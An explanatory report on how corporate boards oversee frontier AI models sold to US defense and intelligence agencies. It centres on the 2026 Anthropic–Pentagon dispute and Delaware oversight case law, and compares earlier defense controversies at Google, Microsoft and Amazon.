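# Board oversight of frontier AI models sold to defense and intelligence customers

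## Boards, AI developers and military customers: the basics

AI companies sell their most capable models to the US military and to US intelligence agencies, which run some of them on classified networks. Board oversight, in this setting, is the work a company's directors do to know what the company has sold, on what terms, and what risks follow. It became a pressing matter in early 2026. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, refused to let the Department of Defense use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, and the department blacklisted the company. (The department has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. "The Pentagon" covers both names.)

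### Directors, managers and stockholders

A company's stockholders elect its directors and vote on a few large matters, such as a merger, but they do not run the company. The directors form the board, which hires and can fire the chief executive, approves major decisions and oversees the rest. Managers do the daily work, which includes writing product rules, negotiating contracts and talking to customers. Most directors serve part-time and have other jobs. They typically meet a handful of times a year and get most of their information about the company from its managers. The chief executive often sits on the board too, so the two groups can overlap. At some AI developers, a trust, a nonprofit or a founder holds much of the power that stockholders would otherwise have.

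Managers handled Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon during their dispute. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, from December 2025 to March 2026. He and Sarah Heck, the head of policy, met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on February 24. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes these exchanges in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. The order is also among the best public accounts of how a frontier model reaches the military. Much of its evidence on that point came from Anthropic, but the government did not rebut it.

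### Frontier models and usage policies

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced its first large awards for such models to Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (the GPT models behind ChatGPT) and xAI (Grok) (CDAO, 2025). All are large language models, which learn patterns from huge quantities of text to answer questions or, with access to software tools, carry out tasks.

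General-purpose AI models are hard for a board to oversee because the seller cannot tell from the product how the buyer will use it. A company that sells a missile knows roughly what the buyer will do with it, but the same copy of Claude can tidy a supply spreadsheet or sort foreign intelligence. The models also make mistakes and can give answers that depart from what their trainers wanted, and the risk grows when they act with little human supervision.

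Developers therefore set out what customers may not do in a usage policy, also called an acceptable-use policy. Anthropic also uses training to shape how Claude behaves, and monitoring software on the commercial version can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. The usage policy, by contrast, is a promise by the customer. Anthropic wrote a looser policy for the Pentagon's suppliers. As of January 2026, it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The district court described it as "a purely contractual limit", since Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it.

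### From the developer to a classified network

In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced that US intelligence and defense agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's AI Platform. Palantir, a data-analytics company with a large defense business, serves here as an integrator, meaning a contractor or cloud company that builds the model into a system and delivers it to the agency.

1. Anthropic trains the model. It makes a separate line for national security users, Claude Gov, which the Pentagon began using in March 2025. On this route Anthropic's agreement is with the integrator, which accepts the usage policy. Anthropic supplies the model and does not operate it afterward.

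2. Amazon Web Services, a cloud company, provides the computing. Under the 2024 arrangement Claude ran through an Amazon service for hosting AI models, in a Palantir environment with government accreditation for secret data.

3. Palantir builds Claude into its own product and supplies that product to the agency. A company in this position, with the direct government contract, is the prime contractor. Michael wrote in March 2026 that Anthropic's terms of service sat in its "existing contract with our Prime contractor", which he did not name.

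4. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before anyone uses it in operations. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. It responds to feedback and requests.

5. Government personnel operate the finished system. Anthropic cannot see their prompts, and it cannot alter the model or shut it down. The model stays as it was on delivery until a newly trained one replaces it.

The Pentagon grades cloud systems by "impact level". Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified work. Level 6 is for secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

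This chain leaves the developer in a weak position. If an analyst breaks the usage policy, Anthropic's contractual complaint is against the integrator, which has its own government business to protect. Palantir's government business is large. *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), puts one Army contract that Palantir won in 2025 at up to $10 billion. The integrator can also replace the model. By September 2026 the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified work off Anthropic's models within weeks, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced" with no effect on operations, according to *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026). Sankar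 had every reason to make the change sound easy, but nobody disputes that Anthropic lost its place in the chain and Palantir did not.

Developers can also contract with the Pentagon directly. In July 2025, the CDAO awarded the four companies contracts of this kind to build prototypes, with a ceiling of $200 million each. The contract documents, released because of a lawsuit, also provide for a two-way exchange of information, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The companies brief the Pentagon on their models and on likely future risks, and the Pentagon may brief them on missions and threats.

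OpenAI went further on February 27, 2026, when it agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Under an amendment of the same date, OpenAI engineers work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region. The agency still decides how to use the system, but a developer on this route has staff close to the work, which Anthropic did not need on the Palantir route.

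### What the military does with the models

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its unclassified AI platform, in December 2025. By the department's count, 1.3 million personnel used it in the first five months, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*. Most of them probably use it for office work. Gemini was available on the platform early, and ChatGPT and Grok joined at the end of August 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

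Document handling is a more sensitive use of AI. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes an October 2026 pilot program that uses AI to help manage how the Pentagon classifies its information.

The main example in intelligence analysis is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 with Google and other companies to pick out people and objects in drone and satellite footage. Maven now also draws on phone locations, social media and radar, and the Army has used it to see the battlefield and choose potential targets. A Pentagon official said in September that more than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Palantir's Maven toolkit included Claude.

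The National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, in cyber operations in the spring of 2026, while the administration was trying to ban Anthropic from government work.

US forces reportedly also used Claude in combat, in the attack on Venezuela and the capture of its president, Nicolás Maduro. In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in its bombing campaign in Iran, including for "target identification", according to The Intercept. The use of models to control weapons is at an earlier stage. Toh and Ayoub report that one successful entry in a $100 million Pentagon contest for directing drone swarms would use an OpenAI model to turn a commander's spoken orders into machine-readable instructions.

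Less evidence is available about higher-stakes uses. Officials release user counts for the office platform, but for Venezuela and Iran the public has only press reports. A director without access to classified information may have little more.

### The problem for a board

A board is accountable for limits on military use that it may not have set. Managers usually draft the usage policy, and general company law does not require them to put each change to a board vote. In negotiations in 2025 and 2026, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use but kept two. A board could reasonably leave such choices to management or insist on making them itself. The customer also influences the limits. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an any-lawful-use clause into every contract for AI services. The clause lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose,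 regardless of the developer's policy. Google's contract reportedly denies the company "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", in language quoted by the Washington Examiner.

Directors may not know how defense and intelligence customers use a company's models. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know. Directors who depend on the chief executive for information will not know either. Asking about uses can also be held against the company. One of Michael's written grounds for calling Anthropic a risk was that its leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active operations. The questioning consisted of a comment by an Anthropic executive to a software vendor, and the district court found no sign that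 the company had tried to stop anything. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use in question.

The customer can punish a developer that refuses its terms. At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Three days is little time for a part-time board to weigh such a threat. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with it. Hegseth later designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington,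 noted in April that the Pentagon had canceled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor. Anthropic could therefore no longer sell to the Pentagon directly or through integrators. It estimates the lost business in the billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The Pentagon has a serious argument. Voters can remove a president but not a company's directors, so Hegseth's complaint that a vendor wanted "veto power" over military operations has some merit. The appeals court majority also took seriously his fear that an overly constrained model might shut down in the middle of an operation. Amodei himself said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The two sides fought over the narrower question of whether a seller may decline to supply its product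 for certain uses, and what the government may do to it in return. Judge Rita Lin of the district court held that the Pentagon is free to pick another vendor but had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. Two of three appeals judges, ruling on the parallel designation, found no retaliation. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

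### Timeline

- June 2018: Google, facing protests from its own employees, decides not to renew its Project Maven contract.
- November 2024: Claude becomes available to defense and intelligence agencies through Palantir.
- July 14, 2025: The CDAO announces awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
- January 9, 2026: Hegseth orders "any lawful use" terms into the Pentagon's AI contracts.
- February 27, 2026: Trump and Hegseth cut off Anthropic; OpenAI announces its classified agreement, the subject of Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026).
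- May 1, 2026: The Pentagon names eight companies for its classified networks, without Anthropic, as Breaking Defense reported.
- August 27, 2026: The district court strikes down one of the two designations.
- September 25, 2026: The appeals court upholds the other by two votes to one, as Reuters reported.
- October 13, 2026: Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case; the request was still open when Morse wrote on November 20.

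## What company law requires of directors

Directors' duties come mainly from the law of the state where a company is incorporated, wherever its offices are. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes Anthropic as a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose alongside stockholders' interests. OpenAI's operating company is also a Delaware public benefit corporation. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Meta were ordinary Delaware corporations at the end of 2025. Microsoft is a Washington corporation, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Texas is friendlier to directors. A 2025 law there lets many companies require stockholders to own a minimum share of the stock, set by the company at up to 3 percent, before they can sue on its behalf.

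Courts in other states often look to Delaware, which has by far the most decisions on directors' duties. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) noted in May 2026 that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk, so lawyers have to reason from cases about banks, ice cream makers and aircraft manufacturers.

### Care, loyalty and business judgment

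The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves and deliberate before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit and not their own. A director who owned part of an integrator and steered a contract toward it would breach that duty.

Courts apply the business judgment rule to most board decisions, presuming that directors decided in good faith, on adequate information and without a conflict of interest. Unless a plaintiff rebuts that presumption, the judge asks only whether the decision had a rational business purpose. In *DSM HoldCo v. Demoulas*, a dispute within the family behind a supermarket chain, the court upheld the board's firing of its chief executive under the rule, according to Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds CEO Termination Under the Business Judgment Rule*.

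The rule would normally protect a board whether it accepts or refuses the Pentagon's terms. A board that accepted them could cite the revenue. Betsy Atkins, who has sat on many company boards, questions the refusal in a March opinion piece, *AI Guardrails and Corporate Governance* (2026). She asks how limits on lawful military use fit with directors' loyalty to shareholders, since the limits shrink the market. Her question is a fair one for Anthropic's board but a weak basis for a lawsuit. Companies turn down lawful business all the time, and a board could give commercial reasons for doing so, such as the model's unreliability or the company's standing with other customers.

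Directors who must accept or refuse an ultimatum face more legal risk from deciding hastily than from either choice. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent because they had approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting with no documents to study. A board with three days to answer, as Anthropic had in February 2026, needs a record of what it read and whom it consulted.

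Even careless directors seldom pay damages. After the *Van Gorkom* decision, Delaware allowed companies to waive money damages for directors' breaches of the duty of care, and most did. The waiver does not cover disloyalty, which includes bad faith, so plaintiffs seeking damages from directors for a failure of oversight must prove bad faith.

### The oversight duty in the courts

Oversight suits usually start from a loss that the board did not choose, such as when employees break the law and the company pays for it. A stockholder then sues the directors on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, and any damages go to the company. The board normally controls the company's lawsuits, so the stockholder must first show, with specific facts, that the directors could not judge the claim impartially. Most oversight suits end at this stage, before any witness testifies. Anthropic's *The Long-Term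 Benefit Trust* points out that only stockholders can sue directors, so a person whose messages an agency searched would have no claim under this body of law.

Directors' duty of oversight is usually named after *Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million to resolve charges that it paid doctors for referring patients. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, because he thought the claim against them was weak. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure information about legal compliance reaches them.

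In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's reasoning and held that the duty of oversight is part of the duty of loyalty. The case concerned a bank that had paid $50 million because employees failed to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act, a law against money laundering. The directors won. Chief Justice Leo Strine later recounted in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) that the board had put considerable resources into compliance.

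Since *Stone*, directors can breach the duty in two ways. They can fail to set up any reporting system, or they can have one and knowingly neglect it, for example by ignoring a red flag. Both require bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job. Gross negligence is not enough, as the Delaware Court of Chancery repeated in August 2026.

*Marchand* showed that a plaintiff could meet this test. Blue Bell made little besides ice cream, and in 2015 its products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Inspectors had found sanitation problems in its plants since 2009, and in 2014 the company received ten positive tests for listeria. The board minutes for that year record no discussion of listeria, only a manager's remark that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. The board had no food-safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring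 managers to pass on safety reports. Its lawyers argued that Blue Bell followed federal food rules and that managers briefed the board on operations. Strine answered that this was management's work, and that the law requires a system at board level, at least for "mission critical" risks. The Supreme Court let the suit proceed.

Proving the claim has taken much longer. A related suit settled for $60 million in 2020, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Set to Face Persistent Outbreak Claims in Delaware* (2025), but the original case reached trial only in early 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Executive Grilled on US Army's Sanitation Concerns* (2026) described how the judge pressed Blue Bell's leaders about sanitation complaints the US Army had made before the outbreak. A customer's complaint can therefore be evidence of what a company's leaders knew. After testimony ended, however, Bloomberg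 Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) rated a win for the directors highly probable.

Two rulings about Boeing, both by Judge Morgan Zurn, show how much a reporting system protects directors. The 2021 case followed two crashes of the 737 MAX that killed 346 people. Zurn found that stockholders had adequately alleged both kinds of breach: that the board had no system for reporting on aircraft safety, and that it failed to respond properly to red flags, including press reports about the crashes, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims* (2021). The claims against officers failed, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. The case settled for $237.5 million, JD Supra reported.

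Boeing then made safety a standing item at every board meeting. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 in flight because workers had removed four bolts and not replaced them. Stockholders sued again, citing ninety-five pages of warnings from the board's own files. In August 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case. Reports to the board had disclosed in 2022 and 2023 that employees were wrongly certifying production steps as complete, and in 2023 that management's efforts had brought no meaningful improvement. Zurn found no red flag, because management was working on the problem and telling the board so. Nelles, Traps and colleagues, who represent Boeing, present the ruling in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* as proof of the value of detailed board records. The contrast with the 2021 ruling supports their view.

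In the Boeing case, the directors had learned that the aviation regulator had opened compliance actions, but Zurn did not treat those notices as red flags because the plaintiffs could not show that the directors knew what the actions were about. That reasoning matters especially for secret work, because an officer who tells the board only that "an issue" has come up on a classified program has probably not given it a red flag in the legal sense. The law could thus protect directors because they know little, although a board that deliberately arranged to stay ignorant would be in a worse position.

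McDonald's stockholders alleged that the company's leaders had ignored sexual harassment. In January 2023 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster refused to dismiss the claim against the head of human resources, holding for the first time in Delaware that officers owe a duty of oversight, as directors do (Goodwin 2023). His opinion, the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), rests partly on the fact that a board gets its information through officers. In March he dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the warnings, and the suit as a whole ended, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023).

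At an AI developer, the executive in charge of national security sales may be the only senior person who hears about a problem, and under *McDonald's* that executive has a legal duty to pass on serious warnings. Internal messages can become evidence against the executive personally. In the more recent *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*, the court dismissed claims that directors had ignored red flags but kept some of these claims against two officers because of their internal communications, according to Sidley (2026). It also allowed a claim that the board lacked an adequate reporting system to proceed.

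### Breaking the law and breaking company policy

The oversight duty applies mainly to breaches of law, and a usage policy is only the company's own rule. SolarWinds (2022) is the closest Delaware case.

SolarWinds sold network-management software to large companies and to agencies that included the National Security Agency. Russian hackers hid malicious code in it and got into the systems of up to 18,000 customers, and the share price fell 40 percent. *Chancery Court Addresses Board Responsibility Under Caremark for Cybersecurity Risk* (Weinstein, Richter and colleagues, 2022) reports that the board had not discussed cybersecurity in the two years before the attack and that a company password was "solarwinds123". Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock still dismissed the suit against the directors, because making two committees responsible for cybersecurity was enough of a system and the board did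 not know about the password. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed.

Glasscock also stressed that no Delaware court had yet held directors potentially liable for failing to monitor a business risk when the company had not broken "positive law", meaning statutes and binding regulations. The plaintiffs pointed to Securities and Exchange Commission guidance and a stock exchange guide, but he found that neither set binding rules for cybersecurity. A developer's own usage policy almost certainly isn't positive law either, since even a regulator's guidance did not qualify.

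A further obstacle is that when an agency uses a model for something the policy forbids, the agency has broken the rule and the developer is the injured party. Sidley's *Bad Investments, Not Bad Faith* reports that in *Marchner v. B. Riley Financial*, a suit over a failed investment, the court held that oversight duties concern a company's internal compliance and not the detection of misconduct by outsiders. A government customer is also an outsider, so the same reasoning could apply to its misuse of a model.

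A developer does not act unlawfully merely by breaking its own policy, for instance by knowingly helping an agency do what the policy prohibits. Even breaking a contract is often a business decision, since a company may choose to do so and pay damages. But breaking a policy can lead to legal liability in other ways.

The most likely source of legal liability is what the company has told investors and customers. If a developer assures investors that its models are off limits for mass surveillance while its executives know otherwise, the false statement may violate securities law. Consumer-protection law covers similar deception of customers. Boeing's experience suggests this risk is real. The oversight suit over the 2024 accident failed, but a federal judge in Virginia had already let a securities-fraud suit go forward, and it was still pending in August 2026.

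A regulator can also turn a company's promise into a legal obligation. Facebook, now Meta, agreed in 2012 to a federal order on user privacy, and stockholders later accused its leaders of failing to ensure that the company complied. Their $8 billion claim went to trial in July 2025, perhaps the first oversight trial of a public company's director, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The parties settled the next day. If an AI developer included its limits on military use in a settlement with a regulator, its directors would have a legal duty to monitor the company's compliance with them.

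A bolder plaintiff might argue that directors can be liable even when no law was broken. Delaware judges have left some room for this argument. The D&O Diary reports that Laster wrote in the McDonald's case that directors cannot act loyally while consciously ignoring evidence that the company is suffering or will suffer harm. Zurn's 2026 Boeing opinion likewise describes a red flag as a sign of law-breaking or of some other coming corporate trauma. Yet the same opinion approvingly cites a ruling that the ignored risks must be obvious legal violations. Sexual-misconduct cases, including McDonald's and the claim against directors and a chief executive that a judge allowed in January 2026, do not resolve the conflict because harassment is generally illegal. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026) discusses the January claim. Glasscock could imagine liability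 for business risk only in an extreme hypothetical. For now, a suit based only on a broken usage policy would very probably fail.

Law firms advise directors to do more than case law requires. *AI in the Boardroom*, by Bafus, Bell and Grasso, says that where AI is a mission-critical risk, boards should set up and monitor AI governance that is not limited to legal compliance. This is sensible management advice, but a court would probably not hold a board liable for ignoring it.

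An any-lawful-use clause makes the developer's usage policy largely irrelevant to the agency's conduct, because the agency exceeds its rights only when it acts illegally. The board loses an early warning. Policies often prohibit things that no court has yet ruled on, so without the clause, a breach would give the developer a reason to ask questions even if the agency had obeyed the law. Under the clause, the board must judge whether the use is legal, and the facts it would need are often secret. A developer that signs the clause and keeps advertising the old limits also risks making a misleading statement.

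### Laws that bind the supplier

Several federal laws apply to a military supplier's own conduct and would count as positive law in an oversight suit.

- The False Claims Act punishes anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money or causes someone else to make one. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth, and a developer can be liable for what it tells an integrator. Damages are triple the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim, and whistleblowers can sue and keep a share. A board should see how the company's promises about accuracy, testing and security compare with its own test results, and it should hear of employees who say the two don't match.

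- Export-control law restricts the transfer of weapons technology, and some commercial technology, to foreign nationals, including a company's own staff inside the United States. This is awkward for AI developers, which recruit researchers from all over the world. A general chat model may escape the strictest rules when a version adapted for targeting does not. Directors would need to know which versions the company treats as controlled and who can get at the files.

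- The Wiretap Act bars the intentional interception of private communications, and the Stored Communications Act limits when communications providers may give customers' messages to the government. Both have exceptions for court orders and other legal process. A developer comes closest to these laws if it hands over its commercial users' chats or lends engineers to an interception program. After the press revealed in 2005 that the National Security Agency had wiretapped Americans without warrants, customers sued AT&T and other phone companies for helping. Congress gave the companies immunity in 2008, but a board cannot plan on being rescued that way. It should get regular reports on government demands for user data and on any staff work with intercepted messages.

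- Criminal statutes punish the unauthorized disclosure of classified information, and government security rules require cleared contractors to protect it and report breaches. A contractor that fails can lose its clearance and with it the business. The board should hear about breaches and bad inspection results, in whatever detail the government permits.

These laws do not generally make a supplier responsible for an agency's illegal search just because the agency used the supplier's product. A board might therefore monitor compliance with all of them well and still learn nothing about how the military uses the model.

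A board may not decide that breaking one of these laws is worth the fine. The business judgment rule does not protect such a decision, even if it is profitable. *Massey Energy* (2011) is the usual authority. Massey ran coal mines, and an explosion at one of them in 2010 killed 29 miners. Stockholders alleged that the chief executive dominated the board, knowingly flouted safety law to cut costs, and openly fought the regulators. The court declined to block Massey's sale to a rival, but found it plausible that the company's leaders had "made a business out of breaking the law", a phrase that the 2026 Boeing opinion quotes. The Boeing plaintiffs relied on *Massey* to challenge production targets that they called unsafe, but failed because they did not allege that the targets themselves were illegal.

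### Relying on officers, experts and committees

Part-time directors cannot check all of this personally. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law protects them when they rely in good faith on company records or on reports from officers, employees and board committees. They can also rely on outside experts if they reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence and if the company chose the expert with reasonable care. Directors lose the protection if they know a report is wrong.

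The protection has gaps for classified work. A lawyer without clearance can give an opinion on the contract but not on a use whose facts are secret. The statute also does not clearly cover an agency's assurance that its program is legal, because the company did not choose the agency as its adviser. Directors who believed such an assurance could still argue that they acted in good faith, and they would probably win unless they had strong reasons to doubt it. They would be safer with an opinion from a cleared lawyer chosen by the company.

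Courts treat board committees leniently. In SolarWinds, the committee members failed to report to the full board on cybersecurity for 26 months, and Glasscock excused both them and the board. Weinstein and colleagues explain that he required only that the committee function and not be a sham. On the same basis, a developer could assign oversight of its military work to a committee of directors with security clearances, even if the committee could tell the other directors very little.

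### A surveillance program and three boards

Suppose a Delaware developer sells a model through an integrator to an intelligence agency. The developer's policy prohibits mass surveillance of Americans. The agency uses the model to analyze millions of Americans' messages, a newspaper exposes the program, and a court rules it illegal. Commercial customers leave, the share price halves, and a stockholder sues the directors.

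In the first scenario, the board had no system for reporting on the company's government work. No committee covered that work, and managers had no instructions to report on it. These facts resemble Blue Bell. The plaintiff would argue that the legality of government use was mission critical. The directors would reply that Blue Bell itself broke food-safety law, whereas here the agency broke the law. They might add that government sales were a small part of the business, while Blue Bell sold almost nothing but ice cream. The suit would probably fail if the developer had only delivered the model, but it would have a real chance if the developer's engineers had helped run the program and broken wiretap law in doing so, because the lack of a reporting system would then have allowed the company's own offense.

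Directors would face much less risk of liability if they had a working reporting system, even if it never revealed the surveillance. For example, they might have received quarterly reports on government contracts that didn't mention surveillance because nobody at the company could see it. The bank's directors in *Stone* won on similar facts. The plaintiff's best argument would be that the directors knew the system didn't cover classified use but took the absence of reported problems as good news. The directors could respond with minutes showing that they had discussed the gap and asked the integrator or the agency for whatever assurances were available. Delaware law requires directors to try to set up a reporting system, but leaves its design largely to them.

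Now suppose a warning did reach the board, because an engineer working at the agency told the general counsel about the program and the general counsel wrote to the directors. If the general counsel reported only a breach of the usage policy, the directors would have a business problem and could respond as they saw fit. If the contract had an any-lawful-use clause, there would be no such breach to report. If the general counsel concluded that the company's own staff were probably violating wiretap law, that would be a red flag, and directors who ignored it would face the strongest oversight claim of all. Courts would presume the directors acted in good faith if they hired a lawyer with a security clearance, questioned the agency and withdrew the engineers while they waited for an answer, even if they acted too late to prevent the scandal. But if they accepted that the work was illegal and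 continued it because the contract was valuable, *Massey* would apply, and a national security purpose would not by itself excuse them.

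## Earlier disputes over defense work at Google, Microsoft and Amazon

Large technology companies argued over military customers long before Anthropic did, mostly with their own employees. Google left a Pentagon drone program in 2018. Microsoft kept an Army headset contract in 2019, and Google and Amazon have held a cloud contract with Israel since 2021. In 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit after journalists exposed a surveillance program, a case much like the hypothetical one above. The directors in these disputes faced similar problems, although most of the products were not frontier models.

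### Google and Project Maven

Google joined Project Maven as a subcontractor in September 2017 and helped train the project's software to flag vehicles and people in drone video for an analyst to check. Google's managers told staff the contract was worth about $9 million. According to a leaked email, Google's share was $15 million over 18 months, and the whole program was expected to grow to $250 million a year.

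Many employees learned of the work from internal discussions or from a Gizmodo report in March 2018. By early April more than 3,000 had signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, arguing that Google should stay out of "the business of war". They asked him to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. Managers answered that the software was for non-offensive uses and that humans reviewed its results. About a dozen employees resigned.

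On June 1 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not seek to renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. A week later Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons work, a ban it dropped in February 2025. It also withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion.

No vote on Maven by the board of Alphabet, Google's parent, has become public, but several directors knew about the dispute because they were also managers. They included Greene, Pichai and the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. The New York Times reported that Brin told employees he had discussed the matter at length with Page and Pichai. Another director, the former chairman Eric Schmidt, led a panel that advised the Pentagon on innovation. The outside directors' job is to check the managers, but it is less clear what they knew.

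### Microsoft's headsets for the Army

In November 2018 the Army awarded Microsoft a contract worth up to $479 million to adapt its HoloLens headset for combat. The headset would show a soldier maps, night vision and the positions of other soldiers. The Army openly said it wanted to make soldiers more lethal.

In February 2019 more than 100 Microsoft employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract. Some had worked on HoloLens believing it was for architects, surgeons and gamers. The signers also asked for a public usage policy and an outside ethics board with the power to enforce it. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, refused within days. He told CNN that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. Brad Smith, the company's president, had already said that employees with ethical objections could ask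 to move to other work.

Nadella was a director, but neither he nor Microsoft has said whether the rest of the board discussed the letter. In 2021 the Army agreed to a production deal worth up to $22 billion over ten years. The program then ran into trouble because of the headset's performance rather than the ethical concerns employees had raised. Soldiers who tested the headset complained of headaches and nausea, and Congress cut the program's funding. In February 2025 Microsoft announced it would hand the program to Anduril, a defense company.

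### Google, Amazon and Project Nimbus

In 2021, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract reportedly worth $1.2 billion to sell cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government, including its defense ministry. Hundreds of their employees objected that year in an anonymous open letter, and in April 2024 some Google employees occupied company offices. Google fired dozens of people, and both companies kept the contract.

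Google's managers had heard similar warnings before they signed the Nimbus contract. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes a confidential report that staff prepared in January 2021, three months before Google won the contract. The staff warned that customers could use Google's cloud to facilitate human rights violations, including in the West Bank, and that Google would have "very limited visibility" into what customers did. Google could not restrict which services or information the defense ministry and the security service moved to its cloud. Customers could use the services for any purpose that did not break the law that applied to them, and Israeli courts would have exclusive jurisdiction. Those terms amount to an any-lawful-use clause like the one Hegseth ordered for the Pentagon five years later.

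Google also hired Business for Social Responsibility, a human rights consultancy, to vet the deal. The consultants recommended withholding AI and machine learning tools from the Israeli military. Google probably could not have done so under these terms. In 2022, The Intercept reported that the defense ministry had access to all of these tools.

A second internal report, written after Google won the contract, noted that Israel could extend it for up to 23 years and that Google had little ability to leave. If Google's terms conflicted with the government's, the reading that favored the government would prevail. Google's staff saw little risk that Israel would violate the acceptable-use policy, but only because they understood the policy as a ban on things like computer viruses and sexual imagery, which they reasoned a government would not post.

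Google has said publicly that Nimbus is not directed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. It also says its usual policy applies. Both statements can be true, but a director would learn little from them, because the defense ministry was a customer for unclassified work, a separate contract was to cover classified work, and the policy was not designed to address the harms staff feared.

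Thomas Kurian, who had succeeded Greene as head of Google Cloud, was to approve the contract personally, accepting these risks. The Intercept mentions no board vote, and the contract's size is one likely reason. Google expected up to $3.3 billion from the Israeli data center between 2023 and 2027, including sales to banks and other companies. That averages at most about $660 million a year, compared with Alphabet's 2020 revenue of $183 billion. A board that reviews only contracts above a certain dollar value could easily miss one of this size.

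In 2025 Alphabet's board took a public position related to Nimbus when it advised stockholders to reject an independent audit of how military and surveillance customers used the company's products. It argued that its existing human rights oversight was enough. Google's staff had written four years earlier that the company could not see much of what the Nimbus customer did, so the argument was weak unless the company had since gained better access. The leaked documents are Google's, so they do not show what warnings Amazon's managers received or whether Amazon's directors saw the terms.

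### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft sold software, engineering help, AI services such as translation, and storage on its Azure cloud platform to Israel's defense ministry. The Associated Press had investigated this business in February 2025, according to The New Arab. Microsoft employees protested, and about a dozen lost their jobs or were arrested.

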